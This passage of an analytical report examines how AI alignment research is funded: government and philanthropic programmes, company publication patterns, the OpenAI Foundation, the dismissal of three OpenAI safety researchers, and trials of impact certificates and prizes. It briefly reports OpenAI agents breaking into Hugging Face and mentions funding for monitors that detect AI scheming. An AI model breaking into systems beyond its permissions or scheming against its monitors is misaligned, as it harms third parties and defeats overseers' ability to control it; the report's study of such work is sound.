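UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants from AISI's Alignment Project, which had raised £27m by then, some of it from AI companies. The average grant was therefore at most £450,000. AISI set up the project partly because today's methods may fail on more capable models, so the work is closer to long-term alignment research than most of what SFF's large grants paid for. Experts review the applications, so professors who have never met a regrantor can also get funding.

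Schmidt Sciences concentrates even more on universities. It funded 27 projects in 2025, and in 2026 it ran calls for proposals on the science of trustworthy AI, on interpretability, and on safety when many AI systems interact. It ran the third call with Google DeepMind and other funders, offering up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1m for larger ones, over one to two years. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the first two calls by summer, but by November it had announced no winners for any of the three.

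In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university-led work on interpretability, control and robustness. Its awards are about $1.5m for one year. That is enough to pay for several researchers and a lot of computing, but a year is very short for a university group that has to hire first. The short term favours groups that already have suitable staff and a project close to ready.

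These programmes name the subjects they fund, which can interest academics who wouldn't otherwise consider alignment but also excludes some unexpected ideas before anyone reviews them. Because the money goes mostly to institutions, an independent theorist like those SFF supported would usually need to join a university or find a partner there.

### Safer and more uniform, or more ambitious?

The strongest case for large grants is that they can fund work with high fixed costs. Redwood's new grant is more than $35m a year, which can pay for experiments that no independent researcher could attempt. Large grants also keep teams together. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate. An outside organisation can do that at short notice only if it already has experienced staff and funding.

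There is less evidence that large grants make work more cautious. SFF gave more than $500,000 to an unorthodox theory programme, and Resolution's plan is not very cautious either. But Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. It also prefers to expand teams that have already done well, which will often mean more of the same work.

Uniformity is a greater concern than caution. Suppose ten groups pursue separate approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If all ten groups joined one organisation and followed a single approach, that approach would need an 89% chance of success to do as well. Real organisations fall between these two extremes. Resolution is pursuing several approaches and will use a small part of its grant to support outside research, but its staff will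 still share leaders, a hiring process and a funder. Merging groups is wasteful unless they are too small to test their ideas properly on their own.

The same recruitment can also weaken other funders. Some of AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, are now leaving for Resolution. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had named no successor by November. Few people can judge alignment research, so a large new organisation may hire them away from funders that would have supported a different approach.

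### Dependence on one funder

Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding will fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, even as its giving more than doubles. But much of the projected drop depends on other funders' plans, the largest of which is the OpenAI Foundation's $250m. By November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

Three of the funders also share a donor, Dustin Moskovitz. He and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and he also supplied $29m of SFF's $63m in 2026 and is one of Lightcone Commons' donors. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving rejects can now apply for some of the same money through different judges. That helps if the first judges made a mistake, but it doesn't protect applicants if Moskovitz's wealth or priorities change.

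The largest grantees would find it almost impossible to replace Coefficient Giving. To cover a single year, Redwood would need more than SFF gave to all 88 recipients in 2025. An organisation in that position has a strong reason to avoid work its main funder dislikes, even if the funder never interferes. Nobody has published evidence that this happens, and it would be hard to detect because proposals that grantees decide not to make leave no record.

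SFF tries to reduce dependence with matching pledges, which it pays only if a grantee raises money elsewhere. These made up $9.7m of its 2025 recommendations, including $1.39m of the $1.61m recommended for MIRI. Pledges can bring in new donors, but they favour groups with public appeal over researchers whose work is hard to explain. Raising the matching money also takes time that a small research group may not have.

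A fall in the value of AI companies could hit many donors at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of their wealth in AI. He asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but said their own guess would have been higher.

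Future funding may increase this exposure. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, as Anthropic has since done. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies, such as Redwood's investigation, would then depend on those companies' valuations.

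Coefficient Giving has dealt with part of this conflict of interest. When it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from policies its grantees support. This protects its independence but not its grantees' income. A few newer funders get their money from somewhat different sources. The Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50m over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund.

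One of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. This is a reasonable argument about total funding, but it doesn't help an organisation with 80 staff and a two-year budget. Long-term theoretical research would arguably be more useful in a slowdown, because there would be more time to finish it, yet it would lose its funding along with everything else.

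## Money from AI companies

A fall in the value of AI companies would also threaten the alignment researchers who work for them. Companies pay these researchers' salaries and computing bills, fund some outside work, and create fortunes that founders, investors and employees can give away. Grant databases never include spending inside a company, so the papers that company researchers publish are the best public evidence of what that money pays for.

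### What company researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The three researchers, who worked for a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked for the company. They put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

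| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (safer alternatives to current methods) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
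| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study safety by design, model organisms or multi-agent safety. They thought these subjects might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. They found no papers on control either, but didn't include it in that list.

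Much of the companies' work was incremental, since it dealt with human feedback, which was already a standard part of training. But research on human feedback also includes speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Interpretability also hadn't yet been shown to be useful for safety, so the companies were taking some risks.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from companies and universities. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from the same three companies plus Meta and Microsoft, and from six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they judged from titles and abstracts that 1,178 were about safety or reliability. Their definition is broader than Delaney and colleagues' and includes subjects such as bias and the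 effects of products already on sale.

Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after dividing credit for papers from several institutions by number of authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. The companies' most cited work was on alignment and testing models before release, while universities did most of the influential research on ethics and bias.

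A few papers can dominate these citation totals. The dataset lacks the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research from 17,709 to almost 31,000. Anyone building a chatbot has a reason to cite that paper, so its citations reflect commercial usefulness as well as any contribution to safety.

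Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to risks that appear once people are using a product. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched. The table converts their counts into rates per 1,000 papers published by each group.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
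| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but universities don't do much better. Companies fall behind mainly in medicine, misinformation and finance. They publish about twice as much as universities on accuracy, relative to their output, probably because customers notice mistakes. Both groups publish very little on persuasion and flattery, and are nearly level there. The true amount of safety research is even smaller, because many matching papers are about something else. Only 26% of those on medicine and 18% of those on finance counted as safety research.

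Neither study shows whether working for a company changes what someone studies. A company may steer its staff towards alignment training, or it may hire people who already work on it. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to companies and back, so a study could follow the same people as they move. If researchers who had studied bias for years usually dropped it after joining a company, that would suggest the move changed their work. If most recruits had never studied bias, the company's choice of whom to hire would be the better explanation.

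Neither study covers anything published after March 2025, so neither can show whether companies have since taken up the subjects they had neglected.

### Why companies favour some subjects

Delaney and colleagues explain much of the pattern by asking how safety research could help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or improve its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does all three. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful and less likely to offend.

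Research on other subjects benefits a company less, or could even harm it. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make long plans and pursue goals persistently, so limiting its tendency to seek power might make it less useful. Research on model organisms could give regulators better evidence that AI systems deceive people. It could also make a company easier to sue, because the company would have known about the danger. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to study such accidents.

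Interpretability research is harder to explain by commercial incentives, because few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may matter more here than those incentives.

Publication counts also depend on what companies are willing to reveal. A paper on how to defend a model may help attackers get around the defence, while interpretability is relatively safe to publish. Suppose a company completes 50 projects on each subject, and publishes 80% of its interpretability work but only 20% of its robustness work. The public record would contain 40 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers, even though the company had divided its effort equally. (These numbers are invented.)

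Companies keep some research secret for commercial reasons. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. The company may have been withholding results from competitors, or its researchers may have been busier with its Gemini models. Surveys also miss some published work because of how they search. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because their criteria excluded Google DeepMind's "Melting Pot", a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems.

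Some other funders already pay for work that companies neglect. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, a form of safety by design. The programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project, and the three companies had published at most two papers on its subject.

### Grants, fellowships and computing for outsiders

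Companies also support research outside their own walls, on very different terms:

| Programme | Size | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, backed by four companies and several philanthropists | Over $10m since 2023 | Companies, non-profits and universities | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5m | Researchers whom the project's reviewers choose | Alignment, including theory |
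| Anthropic's fellowship | About $32,000 a month per fellow | Individuals | Anthropic's research priorities |
| Google DeepMind's joint call with Schmidt Sciences and others | Up to $10m from all funders | Not yet announced | Multi-agent safety |
| NVIDIA's computing pledge | $250m over five years | British research groups | Safety of AI agents |
| Mercor's AI Safety Fund | $5m | American and British institutions | Misalignment, interpretability, control and others |

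The companies backing the first of these funds were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one round, it gave more than $5m to 11 of over 100 applicants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is an average of at least $450,000 each. All 11 recipients were organizations, including four universities, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio.

Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects were on biosecurity or cybersecurity, such as the University of Illinois's tests of whether AI agents that can use a computer pose a cybersecurity risk. Apollo Research got money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI proposed work on groups of interacting AI systems. Companies may therefore help pay outsiders to study a subject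 their own researchers seldom publish on, as Google DeepMind is doing through its joint call.

The AI Safety Fund has probably become less independent of its company backers. At first it was run by a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, then took over. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which leaves little room for exploratory work. Manifund reports no new recipients in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

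OpenAI gave up more control over its $7.5m (about £5.6m), which makes up roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. The project's average grant is £450,000 or less, so the money would pay for at least 12 grants. OpenAI says it only funds more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. The subjects include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, which are very different from most company research. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, but no one has published how much each gave.

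A fellowship gives the company much more influence, because its own staff supervise the work. For $7.5m, Anthropic could support about 58 outside fellows for four months each. That would be good value for a company that wanted more people working on its existing plans, or wanted to get to know possible recruits. OpenAI's arrangement with the Alignment Project would be a better choice for a company seeking ideas its staff would not have thought of.

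NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, is giving computing instead of cash. It will provide $50m of computing a year through British cloud companies, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Recipients include Imperial College London and projects led by Oxford and University College London. At the $15,000 a month that Anthropic provides for each fellow, $50m would supply about 280 researchers for a year.

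Computing on this scale could let universities run experiments they could never have afforded. But it doesn't pay salaries, so it is most useful to groups that already have staff, and it does little for someone working on a mathematical theory. A gift of computing therefore pushes research towards large experiments, even if the donor has no say in which ones.

Independent researchers gain the least from these programmes. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, pays awards only to an applicant's institution and excludes start-ups that sell AI training data. Anthropic's fellowship accepts individuals, but they have to work on Anthropic's priorities.

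### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could have far more influence than any of these programmes, since Manifund expects it to become the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026. The foundation plans to invest more than $1bn across all its programmes within about a year, and $25bn in AI resilience and medical research over a longer period.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now thinks alignment is only part of the problem. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which he leads, therefore divides its money between the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. For model safety, the foundation wants to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

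Alignment researchers can't apply for this money. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes staff-led grantmaking very like Coefficient Giving's. The officer will look for projects, investigate them and make recommendations to the foundation's board. The officer will also decide which organisations ought to exist and find people to start them. A researcher with an unusual idea will depend on someone at the foundation hearing about it.

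The grants will probably be large. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130m for AI resilience, but by November it had publicly named only three people working on the programme and was still advertising for its first model safety grantmaker. A team this small can't investigate hundreds of micro-grants and will find it much easier to support organisations that other funders already trust.

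Outsiders can't check this until the foundation publishes its list of resilience grants. It is more open about its other giving. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced 163 local non-profits that will share $50m and can choose any company's AI tools or none.

The foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a grantee finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's models and customers leave. The grant would have succeeded, but it would also have reduced the foundation's wealth. For every $100bn the stake is worth, a 1% fall would cost the foundation $1bn, about four times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. There is no public evidence that the foundation has avoided funding critical research for this reason, but such evidence is hard to look for without a list of grants. AI company employees who donate or act as regrantors have a similar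 conflict on a smaller scale.

### Does company money silence people?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

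The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

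No one can judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Companies have good reasons to protect some information, especially about security, and METR published a detailed report on the break-in. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything that looks similar.

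Employees are especially exposed because the company provides their salary, computing and access to models, and can take all of them away at once. A researcher with a two-year foundation grant can usually criticise the foundation and still finish the project. Independent funders sometimes object to public statements too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth over his, but he could still apply elsewhere with the same research.

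Companies can also influence research less visibly, by controlling access to data. Strauss and colleagues argue that records of how people use AI products could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so companies have a financial reason to keep the records private. When companies work with academics, they typically restrict access to data and require approval before publication. An academic who needs that data may choose a question the company won't object to.

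Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may design safety tests that its own models will pass. Paying an outside evaluator doesn't fully solve this, because evaluators may get more work if their tests are easy, a temptation financial auditors also face.

Better records would make this kind of influence easier to detect. Evaluators could publicly register a test before running it, so others would notice if the results never appeared. A researcher could then compare the results that companies allowed paid evaluators to publish with results on the same models from evaluators who took no company money. A large difference would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove interference, since companies may give paid evaluators better access.

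### What insiders can study

The best argument for research inside companies is that outsiders often lack the necessary information. Companies have records of conversations with users, reports of safety failures, the data and methods used to shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Some tests also have to happen during a model's training. OpenAI argues that much safety work needs to be closely integrated with building and releasing models, which is hard for an outside grantee.

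A university with a $50m foundation grant still couldn't study a model's training if the company refused to share the details. Even METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

The argument is weaker for other subjects. Delaney and colleagues think universities are well placed to work on interpretability, because researchers can improve its methods without using the largest models. Theoretical work depends even less on companies. A funder could therefore leave research that requires companies' private data to the companies, and concentrate its money on other work.

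Outsiders may also get access without becoming employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The company has set rules on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and when assessors can publish.

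This is less than OpenAI seemed to promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The assessors' funding matters too. Apollo Research, for instance, has received money from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped finance. One grant from a pooled fund is unlikely to affect its judgement much, but readers of its assessments should know about it.

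Strauss and colleagues propose a more general system in which companies would provide records of how their AI products behave, with protections for users' privacy. Approved academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, the law would protect companies and researchers from some lawsuits. Academics could then study products in use without a job or grant from the company that makes them, but companies have little reason to set up such a system voluntarily.

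### Keeping funders independent

Some funders try to avoid conflicts of interest by refusing certain donations. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. As Manifund describes it, though, the policy doesn't exclude investors who own shares in AI companies. No single donor dominates the foundation's funding, so it could probably manage without one who disliked a grant.

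Astralis is also a poor substitute for company money in alignment research. It concentrates on building expertise in Europe and Asia and on international cooperation, although it is considering work on oversight of AI companies. It doesn't accept unsolicited funding requests. In its first 18 months it gave more than $30m to just over 15 organisations, an average of roughly $2m each.

Coefficient Giving has a policy of donating its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This addresses a different conflict of interest, the chance of profiting from rules that its grantees recommend. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027. But the policy covers only these investments, and a donor's other wealth may still depend on AI.

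Researchers who want to avoid company money can also apply to Jan Beckers's GTR AI Safety Fund. It accepts applications at any time from individuals and new organisations, asks for a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to respond within 21 days. It prefers to fund people rather than fixed projects, so recipients should be able to change direction if their first idea fails. However, Beckers is a technology investor, and his commitment of €7m to €17m a year is much less than the OpenAI Foundation expects to spend.

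## Trials of impact certificates and retroactive payment

Impact certificates are supposed to let a funder wait for results while investors pay for the work. So far the trials have been small, and most have disappointed the people who ran them.

### From first sale to final purchase

Suppose a researcher needs $50,000 for a project with a 20% chance of a result that a funder would consider worth $400,000, and an 80% chance of producing nothing. Under the rules in Manifund's *Impact certificates*, the project would go through four steps:

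1. The researcher posts a proposal and asks for at least $50,000.
2. Investors bid for shares in an auction. If the bids don't reach the minimum, nobody pays, so no investor gets stuck with part of a project that can't go ahead.
3. The researcher does the work, and investors can trade their shares in the meantime. An early result that raised the chance of success to 50% would make the certificate worth up to $200,000.
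4. The funder looks at the finished work and offers to buy the shares.

If one investor buys the whole certificate for $50,000 and the funder pays the full $400,000 for a success, the investor receives 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000 on average, a gain of $30,000. But four times out of five, the investor loses the whole $50,000. For the investor to break even on average, the funder must pay $50,000/0.2 = $250,000 for a success.

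In practice the price would have to be higher. If the researcher keeps 20% of the shares, the investor needs the funder to value the whole certificate at $312,500. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year needs $302,500 after two years and about $403,000 after five, which is more than the result is worth. Even with no delay, the investor must be at least 62.5% sure that the funder will still be buying and will pay full value.

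### Does a funder who pays full value gain anything?

A funder that gave this researcher an ordinary $50,000 grant would expect $80,000 of value, a gain of $30,000. With a certificate, the price determines how the funder and the investor split that $30,000.

| Price paid for a success | Investor's expected gain | Funder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $325,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
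| $400,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

A funder that pays full value therefore gains nothing compared with doing nothing, and is worse off than if it had made the grant itself. A commenter raised this objection when Manifund announced its 2024 market. Scott Alexander had already worried about it in *Impact Markets*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He mentions an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure salary for work that foundations might consider worth $10m a year. If certificates caught on, funders might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same research.

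Alexander's answer is that investors may be better at choosing projects. In the example, a funder that chooses for itself spends $250,000 per success. An investor whose projects succeed 40% of the time spends $125,000, so any price between the two leaves both better off. Another commenter pointed out that Alexander had already turned down the proposals in the 2024 market, so investors couldn't simply pick the obviously good deals.

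Both arguments depend on investors finding good projects that the funder missed, but Manifund's pricing rule for 2024, the grant divided by the chance of success, doesn't work for those projects. Suppose the funder had thought the example project had only a 5% chance of success. It would have expected $20,000 of value for a $50,000 cost and refused the grant. If the project then succeeded, the funder could argue that it owes nothing, because there is no grant to divide. Or it could divide the cost by 5% and pay $1m for a result worth $400,000. Investors could not know how a buyer would handle such a case, and Manifund's worked example had a foundation paying full value.

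### Projects that could do harm

An investor can't lose more than the original stake, however much damage a project does. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that this limit could lead investors to back projects they expect to be harmful.

Suppose the example project also had a 10% chance of doing $1m of harm, perhaps by publicising a technique that speeds up the development of dangerous AI. Its expected value would fall from $80,000 to −$20,000, before counting its cost. A funder who understood the risk would refuse the grant. But the investor would still expect to receive $80,000 for $50,000, because the certificate is worth the same whether the project fails harmlessly or causes a disaster.

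Even if everyone agrees that a project is harmful on average, investors in its impact certificates can still profit from the chance that it turns out well. Careful funders can't prevent this by refusing to buy, since the price depends on whichever future buyer will pay most. Ordinary grants have a milder version of this problem, because a bad project needs only one funder who is wrong about it.

People have suggested several remedies, many of them in the comments on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post:

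- **Pay no more than the project was worth at the start.** The funder would pay nothing for the risky project even if it succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that every funder would follow such a rule, and think a project that went well will look safer in hindsight than it was.
- **Require a deposit.** The investor would lose it if the project did harm. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $300,000 to wipe out the expected profit of $30,000. That is six times the cost of the project, and somebody would have to estimate the danger in advance to set the amount.
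- **Require insurance.** A fair premium would be $100,000 (10% of $1m), which would turn the expected profit into a loss of $70,000. Insurers would have to estimate the risk, but they have little experience of pricing rare catastrophes.
- **Let people bet against certificates.** This wouldn't work, because the certificate really is worth $80,000 on average to whoever holds it.
- **Keep risky projects off the market.** This is the simplest remedy, but it needs someone to judge the risks, which removes part of the attraction of certificates.

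A team that was building a certificate market replied that prize contests and ordinary investment already carry this risk, and that it would be a mistake to abandon certificates because of it. But Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding*, the guide to another certificate system, advises against paying retroactively for anything that could do significant harm. In alignment, this rule would exclude research that might make AI systems much more capable, but probably not most courses, events or software tools. None of the trials tested the risk, because the sums were too small to tempt anyone into a dangerous gamble.

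### The 2023 mini-grants

Alexander and Manifund ran the first full trial in 2023, for projects related to forecasting. Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on finished work, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and the median valuation set the price.

Astral Codex Ten reported that only one project made a profit at those prices, a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor had bought the whole project for $300. The teacher expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the course at $7,500. Alexander and Manifund's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, which increased the total offered from $21,125 to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

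The investors still lost money as a group. Two founders who had kept shares received $4,324 between them, so investors got back at most $26,801, about a fifth less than they had put in.

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, partly because he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The largest investment, $8,000, subsidised betting on a prediction market, and the judges struggled to see what it added. Nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a news-style website for forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000, more than all but one of the 18 funded projects. An ordinary grant would have paid his costs without requiring him to guess a price.

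Another project was unfinished when the judges met, a problem that would be worse in alignment. Devansh Mehta was building a certificate market for investigative journalism in India, and the judges had to predict its success, as ordinary grantmakers do. One judge recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander felt he had failed Mehta and offered the certificate's holders a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

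Using the median protected the buyers from one judge's mistake, but it also gave a single enthusiast almost no influence. Investors who expect a panel to judge this way have reason to avoid projects that only a few people will appreciate. Retroactive payment can therefore be as conservative as a committee grant, even though the panel sees the results before it decides.

### Essays and community projects

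Manifund's next trial, which went worse, involved an essay contest on AI risk that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held in 2023. The contest received 135 entries, according to its organiser, Jason Schukraft (2023), and six winners shared $225,000 (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The prize money averaged about $1,700 per entry, but most entrants would win nothing, so they had a good reason to sell a share of their possible winnings in advance.

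Few entrants wanted to use impact certificates when Manifund tried them with an essay contest. Manifund approached the organiser too late to become an official partner, and only five essays got certificates, none of which won. In its review of the year, Manifund rated this trial 2 out of 10, compared with 7 for the mini-grants. It also questioned whether certificates suit essays, since the investment comes after the essay is written and can't help anyone write it.

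Two more small trials ended in early 2024. Manifund paid $16,000 for 12 projects that served users of Manifold, the prediction market it grew out of. Manifund offered to buy shares every month, but nobody accepted until the final round, because the earlier offers covered only the work done so far. The best projects had raised nothing from investors, which suggested to Manifund that a simple prize would have worked just as well. The other trial, an essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk, offered $6,000 in prizes and attracted no investors.

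### The 2024 market

The largest trial followed Alexander's 2024 grant round. He gave $1.35m directly to 33 projects, and more than 50 of the other applicants offered certificates instead. Five funders expressed interest in buying them a year later: the next round of Alexander's grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and two other funds from the effective altruism movement. According to Manifold's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, the organisers had also hoped for buyers from fields such as biology and social science, but all five funders already gave to this kind of project.

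Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, or roughly $4,200 each, compared with $41,000 for each of Alexander's direct grants. Even this overstates investors' interest, because a third of the money came from a donor. Halfway through, Manifund noticed that the market was getting little attention and recruited 24 people to invest $500 each of the donor's money. One of them got an extra $5,000 for thoughtful comments, which brought the donor's contribution to about $17,000.

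The projects that reached their minimum funding included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo and a plan to hand out copies of a novel that has drawn many people to alignment, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. Both are field-building projects. Alignment researchers could also have used the market, and the possible buyers included a fund that knew the subject well, but there is little sign that investors paid for any research.

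It is unclear whether the buyers ever paid. They were due to assess the projects in 2025, but none appears to have announced a purchase. At least one had money to spend, since Alexander held another grant round that year. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists its awards, the largest of which were $100,000 or more. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, so anyone still holding a certificate has lost one possible buyer. An investor in 2024 could hardly have foreseen the closure, and the risk of a buyer closing is far greater for a five-year project than for a six-month one.

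By then Manifund had turned to other programmes. While it waited for the 2023 mini-grant projects to finish, a donor who liked the Future Fund's regranting offered about $1.5m for a similar scheme. Manifund sent $2.01m to projects as grants that year and only $45,000 through certificates. In 2024 it admitted that it hadn't yet found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

Manifund had several explanations. A certificate market needs founders, investors and buyers all at once, and buyers are the hardest to find because most donors think of giving as paying for future work. Good investors need the same skills as good grantmakers, who are scarce. Many participants found the auctions and valuations confusing, and assessing finished work took longer than expected. The mini-grants needed five judges to give away $31,000. In theory, retroactive funding saves effort because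 the funder can ignore the failures, but at this scale it saved much less effort than running the market took.

Larger sums might solve some of these problems. An investor with $50,000 at stake has more reason to study a proposal than one with $500 of somebody else's money. But a project raising that much could also set up an ordinary company, which can already sell shares to investors and take payment from funders under well-understood laws.

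### Prizes without investors

A simple prize avoids most of this complexity, and alignment funders have used prizes for years. In 2023, AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for new work on two problems, one of which was corrigibility (how to build AI systems that accept correction). It received 118 submissions and gave seven of them between $5,000 and $16,000 each, and another five $1,000 each.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which the alignment researcher Max Harms manages, is running the main current trial. Researchers don't have to apply for its prizes, because Harms looks for good work published during 2026. The fund paid $27,000 in July and announced another $48,000 in September, according to Manifund, and it hopes to add more than $60,000 in December. That would bring the year's total to over $135,000, close to the $132,000 it gave as grants in its first round.

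The July prizes can't have encouraged much new work, since the fund had only just started. The fund can affect what people attempt only if they expect later prizes. To strengthen that expectation, Harms (2026) promised in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that excellent work could win more than once, and that if the fund continues, it will keep some money for research from previous years. But he couldn't guarantee that it would continue.

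Harms is the only judge, so researchers may try to guess what he likes. But he set aside some of the prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which shows that they don't need to agree with him.

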